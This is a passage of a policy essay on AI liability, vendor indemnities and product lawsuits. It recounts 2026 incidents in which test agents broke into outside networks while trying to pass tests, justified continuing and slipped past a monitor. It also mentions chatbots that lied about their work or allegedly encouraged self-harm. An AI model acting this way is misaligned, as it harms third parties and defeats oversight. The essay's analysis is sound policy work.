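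But the customers bargained for control of their data, and none of those Anthropic quotes asked for evidence that the model itself is aligned. Anthropic chose the quotations to promote a data product, so they were unlikely to cover much else. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published when it released the next version of the model, lists price, data retention and safeguards as the subjects of customers' feedback. A bank's compliance department knows how to ask where its data is stored, but it is much less clear what it should ask about alignment or how it would check the answer.

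Business customers heard about the break-ins. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned companies that use agents that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Even so, the October reports from CBS News and Engadget mention investigations and lawsuits but no customer that cancelled a contract. Businesses rarely announce such cancellations, and many would wait for a contract to expire.

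OpenAI's revenue seems to have grown quickly throughout. The Business Times put it at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since an increase of about 70% in under seven weeks is very large. If both figures are roughly right, customers did not leave in large numbers.

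Some buyers may have cared about the break-ins even if OpenAI's total revenue didn't show it. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a better model can raise total revenue while some customers leave or spend less than they would have. The July attack did not affect customers' data or the products they used, and OpenAI could truthfully say that those products had protections that the test agents lacked, so a sensible buyer might have decided that the incident had little bearing on its own risk. A buyer who wanted to punish OpenAI would probably have turned to Anthropic, but Anthropic had announced its own break-ins nine days after OpenAI, and customers who couldn't tell which company was safer had no way to reward it.

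### Safe and unsafe products at the same price

The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), taking used cars as his example. The owner of a car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer does not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers lower their offers.

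Suppose a safe AI agent is worth $100,000 a year to a firm and costs its maker $85,000 to supply. An unsafe agent does the same work, but its rare failures cost the firm an average of $40,000 a year, so it is worth only $60,000. It costs its maker $50,000 to supply. If buyers could tell the agents apart, they would choose the safe one, because it leaves $15,000 for buyer and seller to share, while the unsafe one leaves only $10,000.

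Now suppose that buyers can't tell which agents are safe, and that half the agents on sale are. Buyers will pay at most $80,000 for either kind. The maker of the safe agent loses $5,000 on each sale, so it leaves the market or drops the alignment method. Once buyers realise that only unsafe agents remain, they pay no more than $60,000, although every one of them would have paid more for an agent they knew was safe.

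A certificate that buyers trusted would solve the problem, as long as it added less than $5,000 a year to the cost of each safe agent. But it would work only because the buyer suffers the losses. If $30,000 of the $40,000 in losses fell on other people, the unsafe agent would be worth $90,000 to the firm. It would leave $40,000 to share, compared with $15,000 for the safe one, so even a perfectly informed firm would buy the unsafe agent. Hugging Face and the Australian government were in the position of those other people, so better information for buyers would not protect them.

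Buyers in the real market have the same problem with information. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites its own tests to claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through software that other organisations rely on. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3%, with OpenAI's filters against cyber-attacks switched off. Both claims could be true, since a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one, but a buyer that can't test the models itself has no way to decide which matters more.

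Developers also have trouble judging these incidents. In July, Anthropic judged that its own were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after more thorough analysis. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless about possible harm. Its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer types of monitor would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic needed weeks to change its mind even with the model, the records and a team of specialists, none of which a customer has.

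### Whom buyers could trust

In an online exchange in 2024, one participant suggested that a company that could prove its AI was aligned would gain a commercial advantage over rivals that could not. Another expected the advantage to be small, like shoppers' preference for products with environmental or social labels. The proof would probably be very complicated, and the sceptic doubted that as many as 500 people could check it, or perhaps that anyone could.

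The first participant replied that the comparison with labels was unfair, since customers gain nothing personally from a company's good works but would benefit from an AI that doesn't turn on them. The participant added that customers wouldn't have to understand the proof. They could defer to a regulator or a government institute, just as people commonly rely on a few specialists to check whether something is safe.

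They returned to the subject in 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o. The sceptic had become more doubtful. Several companies had released models that blatantly lied about their work, and customers, including the sceptic, had complained but kept using them because they were more capable. The sceptic thought companies would probably fix the faults people met every day, and would then look responsive, but that a seriously misaligned model might behave well in everyday use. The other participant agreed with much of this, but thought that if researchers repeatedly caught AI systems carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory, customers might worry enough to want a model that was less likely to do it.

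The 2026 incidents provided some evidence of that sort from real networks. But the agents were mostly trying to pass tests, which may worry customers less than an AI with its own plans. The reply that customers can defer to specialists seems right, especially for a proven method, which by definition has already convinced informed outsiders. Airline passengers fly because they trust the people who checked the aircraft's software. So the number of people who can follow the proof matters less than whether buyers have a specialist they trust and whether developers give that specialist enough access.

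OpenAI gave the investigators narrow access. It asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But agents had been using message boards since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the questions a customer would most want answered, which are how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would succeed. The investigators took no payment, and Greenblatt thought the access to agents' raw reasoning set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that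 of the American agency that investigates air crashes, compelled by law if necessary.

Anthropic has offered METR more, under an eight-week agreement that can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. This is closer to what METR recommends. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should examine which parts of a model's training caused its behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. METR admits that such an investigation could take months.

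Both arrangements began after something had gone wrong, but a buyer needs the answer before signing a contract. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company to check what it does. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The FTC's investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and private certificates such as AIUC-1 are available in the meantime.

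A proven method would make an auditor's job easier. Today nobody can certify that a model is aligned, but with a proven method an auditor could compare a company's training records with the method's requirements, much as an inspector checks that a building has fire doors. The auditor would also have to establish that the company had used the method everywhere, including on research models that never go on sale, which could be a big job. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to find the rest. OpenAI expects the search to take months with full access to its own records, whereas the outside investigators had six days.

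## Vendor indemnities: what AI companies agree to pay for

A business that can't judge whether an AI agent is safe could ask the vendor to pay if the agent proves unsafe. The usual contract term for this is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs from a stated cause. AI companies already give indemnities for copyright claims. If a firm publishes text that a model wrote and a newspaper sues the firm for copying, the vendor pays for the firm's defence and any damages.

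A similar promise about agents could help buyers who can't tell safe products from unsafe ones. In the earlier example, the safe agent cost its maker $85,000 a year to supply and the unsafe one cost $50,000. If both makers promise to pay for failures, the unsafe agent's average losses of $40,000 raise its maker's cost to $90,000, while the safe one still costs $85,000. The maker of the safe agent can then offer the lower price, so the buyer can choose by price without knowing anything about alignment.

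Vendors offer indemnities more readily when they can estimate the losses and reduce them. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, and each year two of them lose copyright cases that cost $2 million each. Covering these losses costs the vendor $400 per customer a year. If a filter would prevent three-quarters of them, the cost falls to $100, so the vendor has good reason to insist on the filter.

The risks that vendors agree to cover are imperfect evidence of which risks they think they can price or control, because a vendor may also cover a risk to win a sale. Microsoft said it was responding to customers' worries about liability when it extended its copyright promise to Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models.

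### What the copyright promises cover

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that a model's outputs, or the data Anthropic trained it on, infringe someone's intellectual property. Anthropic pays any judgment and any settlement it has approved. It chooses the lawyers and runs the defence, but customers can reject a settlement that would make them admit wrongdoing.

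Google Cloud offers one indemnity for its use of training data and another for outputs. In April 2026, Google Cloud's (2026) list of covered products included the generally available versions of its Gemini models and of its image and video generators. Microsoft promises to defend customers and pay judgments against them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to outputs for enterprise customers and for businesses that connect their own software to its models. The indemnity excludes test versions of products and a feature that creates synthetic voices.

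All four companies exclude trademark claims over a customer's use of an output in trade, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* for Google and TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*. A vendor can do little to stop a customer from putting a generated logo on packaging without checking whether another company already uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't cover customers who knew, or should have known, that they were infringing. Google's cover ends if a customer uses an output after the rights holder notified the customer of a claim.

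Small differences in wording could decide whether a customer is covered. Anthropic doesn't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes to an output. OpenAI's exclusion, read literally, applies whenever the customer has modified the output or combined it with another company's products, even if the change didn't cause the dispute. Most firms edit a draft before they publish it, so that reading would leave many of them without cover.

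Neither company caps its indemnity. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI exempted its output indemnity from any limit on liability and agreed not to weaken it materially without the customer's written consent. Its January 2026 terms still exempt indemnities from the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), part of a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

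In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors over how it had obtained copies of books for training. The case did not involve any customer's output, so the figure is a poor guide to what the indemnity will cost. But it shows that copyright owners can organise and collect large sums, and Anthropic still promises to cover claims about its training data without a cap. The terms containing that promise date from June 2025, before the settlement, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

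That promise may cost Anthropic less than it appears to. If courts held customers liable because of how a vendor had trained its model, the vendor would probably lose much of its business anyway. It would also want its own lawyers to argue the case. A vendor may therefore cover a risk it can't control well, because it would suffer most of the loss even without the indemnity.

Some vendors do refuse. IPsoft's *Generative AI* terms leave claims of infringement by outputs out of the company's indemnity.

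### Microsoft's required mitigations

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets detailed conditions on the company's indemnity. The conditions apply to customers who build products on Azure OpenAI Service, or on other services that let them change the safety settings. Customers who use Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, where those settings are fixed, don't have to meet them.

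A publisher that uses Azure OpenAI Service to build a writing assistant must give the model a standing instruction to avoid infringing copyright. It must also test the assistant for output that reproduces other people's work, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report of the results. It must switch on two filters, one that blocks protected text and one that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions.

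A programming assistant needs a similar filter for protected code. The customer can set this filter to label matches instead of blocking them, but must then comply with any licence cited in the label. Customers can also run the filters asynchronously, in which case a warning may come after the output. Microsoft doesn't cover text flagged late, and it covers code flagged late only if the customer complies with the licence. For image generators, only the general requirements for an instruction and tests apply.

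Microsoft can add requirements to the list. Customers usually have six months to adopt a new requirement, but requirements for a new service or model can apply from its launch. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim must prove that it met every condition.

Here, a contract makes a safety technique standard without a new law or court ruling. Microsoft chooses the safeguards, and customers must use them to keep their indemnity. The effect probably extends beyond copyright, because a company that turns on the jailbreak filter to protect itself from publishers' copyright claims also makes its product harder to misuse in other ways.

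OpenAI uses a looser version of the same idea. Its indemnity doesn't apply if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters and safety features. Google Cloud says it offers its output indemnity on the assumption that customers follow responsible AI practices. Anthropic's exclusions don't mention filters, so a vendor can evidently offer such an indemnity without requiring customers to adopt a technique.

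Microsoft's conditions are also easy to meet, because Microsoft has already built the filters and customers only have to turn them on, write an instruction and run some tests. If a safeguard made a product much slower or less useful, more customers might give up the indemnity. It is hard to know how many customers meet even these conditions, because Microsoft asks for proof only when a customer makes a claim. A firm that skipped the tests might not realise it had no cover until someone sued it.

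A proven alignment method would also be harder to require in this way if it worked by changing how developers train their models, because Microsoft's customers can switch on a filter but can't retrain GPT-6 Astra. The condition would have to apply to the developer instead. Microsoft could, for instance, indemnify customers only for models whose developers had used the method. It would have a reason to do this only if it had agreed to pay for the models' misbehaviour.

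### When an agent causes the damage

OpenAI's terms treat the actions of its agents very differently from copyright. OpenAI calls its autonomous agents "dots" and makes customers who use them "responsible for actions they take" and for any purchases the agents make on their behalf. Customers must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. ConductAtlas recorded this change on 30 September 2026, the same week that news broke of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing may be a coincidence, since a company that offers a new kind of agent needs terms for it.

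A customer could still try to claim under the general contract. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. If the documentation stated that an agent would stay within its permissions, a customer whose agent broke into a supplier's network might have a case. Anthropic, by contrast, provides its services "as is" and doesn't warrant that they are accurate or free of errors.

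Even a customer with a good case may recover little. Suppose a firm pays Anthropic $200,000 a year, and an agent wipes its order records, which costs the firm $3 million. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees of the previous 12 months, so the firm would recover at most $200,000. It might get nothing, because the terms also rule out damages for lost data and lost profits. OpenAI's agreement has the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the cap remains in the 2026 version.

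These are published terms, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better ones. Other vendors may offer more, and a firm may also be able to buy insurance, since some insurers have begun to cover mistakes by AI agents.

Some indemnities require the customer to protect the vendor. Under the 2025 agreement, customers who build a product on OpenAI's models must cover claims against OpenAI related to that product. Anthropic's customers must cover claims against Anthropic related to the data they supply or to uses that break its policies. In a version of Google's terms for US government buyers, published by Carahsoft, customers indemnify Google for use that breaches its restrictions, where the law allows them to. Google extended its general restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, and customers may not use those agents for high-risk activities.

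These clauses can reduce *D*, the fall in a developer's expected damages when it adopts a proven method. The contract's cap does not bind people who never signed it, so if an agent in a customer's product harms one of them, that person can sue OpenAI for the full loss. But OpenAI can then ask the customer to reimburse it. If the customer can pay, OpenAI saves little in damages by making the agent safer.

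Customers who expect to bear these losses should be willing to pay more for a safer agent, which may restore the pressure on the developer through *S*, the extra profit from sales. But this works only if customers can tell which agents are safer, and a contract can shift risk from the developer, which knows most about the model, to a customer who knows much less. The developer still keeps some of the risk, because a small customer could not reimburse it for a very large judgment.

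### Whether a proven method would change the terms

Vendors may be more willing to cover copyright claims than harm done by agents because they don't yet know how to make agents reliable. After the break-ins of 2026, even the developers had trouble judging their own agents, which makes it impossible to put a sensible price on a promise about how those agents will behave. If a proven method made serious failures rare and their frequency predictable, the first vendor to use it could offer a guarantee that its rivals couldn't afford to match. Indemnities would then give vendors a commercial reason to adopt the method, even though customers couldn't judge it themselves.

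The other explanation is that vendors limit their liability whenever customers let them. ConductAtlas has found clauses of the same general type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, including the retailer Target and the online medical service Teladoc. Because companies with very different products use such clauses, finding one in an AI contract is weak evidence about alignment. A developer with a proven method might keep the cap because its customers had already accepted it.

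The copyright promises count against the strongest version of this second view. Vendors that cap their liability for almost everything else agreed to cover copyright claims without a cap, because customers were worried about those claims and vendors were competing for customers. The large buyers that persuaded Anthropic to redesign its data retention could also ask for cover against an agent's mistakes, and they would be more likely to get it once a vendor could offer it without risking financial ruin.

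But even with a proven method, vendors would face problems that are less serious in copyright. An aligned agent can still cause a large loss by following a careless instruction, and a customer with a guarantee has less reason to supervise it (moral hazard). A vendor would probably respond with its own list of required mitigations, such as spending limits and human approval for large payments. OpenAI already imposes some duties of this kind in its agent terms, but it doesn't promise to compensate customers who meet them.

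A fault in a model may also affect many customers at once because it is present in every copy, whereas copyright disputes over outputs mostly concern particular works. If a vendor promised 5,000 customers up to $1 million each, a single fault that affected all of them could cost it $5 billion. The vendor could safely remove the cap only if the method made such an event very unlikely, which is harder to demonstrate than good average behaviour.

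A guarantee with a low cap does little to separate safe products from unsafe ones. In the example of the two agents, suppose the unsafe agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $4 million loss, an average of $40,000 a year. A full guarantee raises its maker's costs to $90,000 a year, above those of the safe agent's maker. If the guarantee covers only one year's fees, about $90,000, the expected payout is $900 a year. The unsafe agent then costs its maker $50,900 a year to supply, so the company can charge much less than the safe agent's maker while offering customers the same guarantee.

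## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the legal standard of care

AI companies' contracts don't limit what they owe to strangers whom their products injure. The prospect of lawsuits could make a proven alignment method effectively compulsory, even if no law requires it. Once a court has found one company negligent for leaving the method out, its competitors have to expect similar rulings.

### When leaving out a precaution is negligent

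The American judge Learned Hand turned negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board. On his account, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice *B* has to be compared with how much the precaution lowers the expected loss.

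Suppose an alignment method costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The method saves an expected $100 million a year, twice its cost, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

The developer's own incentive is even stronger. Without the method, it owes damages whenever the loss occurs, an average of $200 million a year. Using the method counts as reasonable care, so the developer would then owe nothing even if the loss occurred. *D*, the saving in expected damages, is therefore $200 million, and the method pays for itself as long as victims recover more than a quarter of what they are owed. But if the method cost $110 million, leaving it out would no longer be negligent, and *D* would fall to zero.

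Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic. They ask what a reasonable company would have done, and often start with what other companies do. That would work against a new alignment method that hardly anyone uses, but Hand had addressed this problem 15 years earlier.

In March 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges that the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs received them and took shelter, but these two had no working radio. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still found the two tugs at fault. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

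So AI companies could not avoid liability by all refusing to use a proven method, and one developer's use of it might be enough to show it was practical. Radio was an easy case, though, because anyone could buy a set cheaply and nobody disputed what it did. If the first company to find an alignment method kept it secret, a court could hardly blame the others for not using it.

### The reasonable alternative design

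Someone injured by a product can also argue that its design was defective. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful. This test is similar to Hand's, but it applies to the product instead of the maker's conduct. If there were a proven alignment method, the victim could argue that the same model trained with that method was a reasonable alternative.

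Bowen Wan's family is suing OpenAI over her death. Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned the reduction and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers say OpenAI's published rules firmly forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice carries less weight. They argue that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

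The argument is clever because it uses a safeguard that protects publishers as evidence that a safeguard for patients was feasible. But a court would also have to consider what people would lose if ChatGPT refused to discuss prescriptions, since more than 300 million people a week ask it about health. The allegations remain unproven.

An August 2026 decision by California's Supreme Court limits how far this kind of argument can go in the state. Patients had accused the drug company Gilead of delaying a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits from an older one. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* explains that the patients did not claim the older drug was defective, and that the court refused to make Gilead liable merely for being slow with a better one. The majority feared that juries would judge old research decisions with hindsight, and doubted that a rule could be confined to companies that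 "knew" their new product was safer. The vote was nominally 6–1, according to Legal Newsline's *Manufacturers can’t be sued for not rushing ‘better’ products to market*.

An AI company that had found a proven method but kept selling its old model would surely cite this case. A victim could answer that the old model was defective because the company could have trained it with the method. The Gilead patients never made that kind of argument about their drug. The outcome may then depend largely on when the company sold the model, since courts usually judge a design by what was possible at the time of sale. But an AI company runs its model again for customers every day, so it isn't obvious when the sale took place.

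### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app run by Character Technologies. According to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia said that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had gone to work.

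In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, Futurism reported.

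The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

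Her distinction between design and expression would be hard to apply to an alignment method, because a developer's choice of training method looks like a design decision, but a chatbot shows the effects almost entirely in words. California courts may be willing to separate the two. In June 2026 a judge there upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a young user because the evidence concerned the platforms' design and not their content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The speech defence should matter less for agents, since actions such as breaking into a computer are hard to describe as expression.

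Conway's ruling decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. The law professor Eric Goldman (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*) expected the ruling to encourage more suits, but thought that early wins like this might prove to be false hope. *Garcia* didn't test that, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it along with four cases from New York, Colorado and Texas. As a result, other developers didn't learn what a jury would have required, and because the terms were not available, they didn't learn what the settlement cost.

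Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company was also losing $8–9 million a month. On 2 December it announced a buyer for its app, though CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that a judge still had to approve the sale.

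### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and validated his self-destructive thoughts. They argue, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Under that test, the family could prove a defect without identifying a better design.

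OpenAI denies liability and blames Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*).

By then more families had sued. In early February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases and put them all on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports how the lawyers described eight of the cases when they requested the grouping. Five concerned deaths, and only two involved minors. In four, the families argued that OpenAI was negligent because ChatGPT's conduct broke California's criminal law against assisting suicide. If a court accepted that argument, the families could use the criminal law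 to define reasonable care and would rely less on Hand's formula.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on 14 October, that the lawyers expect to join the group. There are no reports of a trial date in *Raine* or of a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI continues to contest the point elsewhere. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product.

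### What the companies changed

Both companies added safety features after these deaths, but the suits did not cause all of them.

Character.AI announced changes for younger users in the week Garcia sued. It already had a pop-up that directed people who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line, so her suit can't have prompted it, though her son's death may have. In December 2024, days after families in Texas sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers, and in March 2025 it began sending parents reports on their children's use. By the end of November 2025 it had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

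The ban came more than a year after Garcia's suit, and by then the FTC had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots and senators had proposed a law against offering them to minors. The suits still helped indirectly. Garcia (2025) testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the lawsuits prompted California politicians to pass chatbot safety bills. Her case may have influenced the industry more by making legislators aware of what had happened than through the threat of a large award.

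OpenAI's parental controls are the clearest case of a suit having an effect. The company announced them a week after the Raines sued and launched them on 29 September 2025, with alerts for parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI said some of this work was already under way, and its work on emotional reliance for GPT-5 preceded the suit. But without the suit and its publicity, it is hard to explain why OpenAI set a one-month deadline for a feature aimed so directly at the family's complaint.

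OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Bowen Wan died, but it had announced the retirement in January, before her death and her parents' lawsuit, so neither prompted the decision. Earlier lawsuits over GPT-4o may have made OpenAI more eager to retire the model, but the company's stated reason was that few people still used it.

Most of these features didn't change the model. The companies checked ages, alerted parents or turned some users away, which can be cheaper than making a chatbot behave well in a long and troubled conversation. A developer facing liability for a dangerous agent might likewise withdraw it from a few risky uses and leave its training unchanged. This could prevent harm effectively, but it wouldn't spread an alignment method.

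### Proving that the method would have helped

A victim must prove that the company was careless and, in most American cases, that taking care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. OpenAI disputes that causal link in *Raine* and questions whether any "cause" can be attributed to the death. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for it.

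The victims in the earlier example could lose under the same requirement. The method cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, so if a disaster happens without it and statistics are the only evidence, there is a 50% chance that the method would have prevented it. "More likely than not" requires more than 50%, so the victims lose. *D* is then zero, even though the developer was negligent by a wide margin. If the method had cut the risk to 0.5%, the chance that it would have prevented the disaster would be 75%, and the victims would win.

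Such a case could still succeed with evidence about the particular accident, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, where other tugs had heard the forecast and stayed safe. AI offers an unusual chance to get this evidence, because a developer can run a model through the same situation again. OpenAI did something like this when it repeated its July test with ChatGPT's normal safeguards. A victim could ask for a similar comparison between models trained with and without the method, but training a second model is expensive, and the victim would need the developer's records and probably its cooperation.

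A company can also argue that another person's crime caused the harm. OpenAI does so in response to claims over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Courts may still hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen. Whether a proven alignment method would have helped depends on what the method does. One that delivers operator control would have made the model more obedient to the gunman. The defence is weaker when an AI agent causes harm without being told to. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

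Companies also rely on their terms of use. In *Raine*, OpenAI cited terms under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk. Such a waiver may fail against a child, and it can't bind people who never accepted the terms. The accidents that worry people most would harm such people, so the waiver should matter least in those cases.

Judges and juries would also have to decide whether the method works, probably after hearing experts paid by each side. Even Anthropic misjudged its own agents' break-ins at first, so a jury could easily make a mistake. The decision would be much easier if informed outsiders already accepted the method. Until they accept one, a developer can plausibly say that nobody knows what reasonable alignment work looks like.

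Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid these problems. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it mainly of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, as Bernard and Hendrix report. States can often penalise misleading claims without proving that the claims caused a particular injury. If a company falsely advertised that it used a proven method, a state could seek to penalise it before anything went wrong, but a company that made no such claims would face less risk from this kind of suit.

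In November, four non-profit organisations asked a California court for an injunction, an order to act or stop acting, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely on the July attack and later incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. An injunction could in principle require an alignment method directly, without waiting for a disaster. A judge would probably hesitate to choose how five companies train their models, but less so if experts agreed on the method.

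### New laws and bills

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave this to the courts, because broad legal principles have coped with earlier inventions, whereas rules written for one technology soon become outdated and tend to favour established companies. An advantage of a flexible standard of care is that it could incorporate a new alignment method without new legislation. But the standard develops only when courts decide cases, and *Garcia* settled after 15 months without a decision on liability.

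The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims easier. It covers software, including AI systems, but exempts some free software, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Companies can't use a contract to escape this liability.

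These rules address several obstacles that American families face, and they could help a European victim who can't explain how a model went wrong. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its losses. A product is also not defective just because a better one exists, which is close to what the California court decided about Gilead's drugs. Developers can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could excuse the kind of rare failure that catastrophic safety is meant to prevent.

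US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products under federal law, which would end the argument OpenAI is making in Florida. Individuals, states and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and developers could not use their terms to limit liability unreasonably. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

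As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and developers could have used a certificate to defend themselves against suits over injury or property damage. If certifiers required a proven alignment method, such a defence could spread it quickly. The defence could also protect developers who met a weak standard, which certifiers might be tempted to offer as they competed for customers. The governor signed SB 813 in 2026, but the defence comes from the original proposal, and the signed law may give developers no protection from suits. A certificate could still help persuade a jury that a company had taken reasonable care.

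Other bills would reduce developers' liability more openly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish details of how their models work and where they fail. The bill relies on professionals to catch the AI's errors, which is reasonable for mistakes in a draft contract but less reasonable for faults that no user could see.

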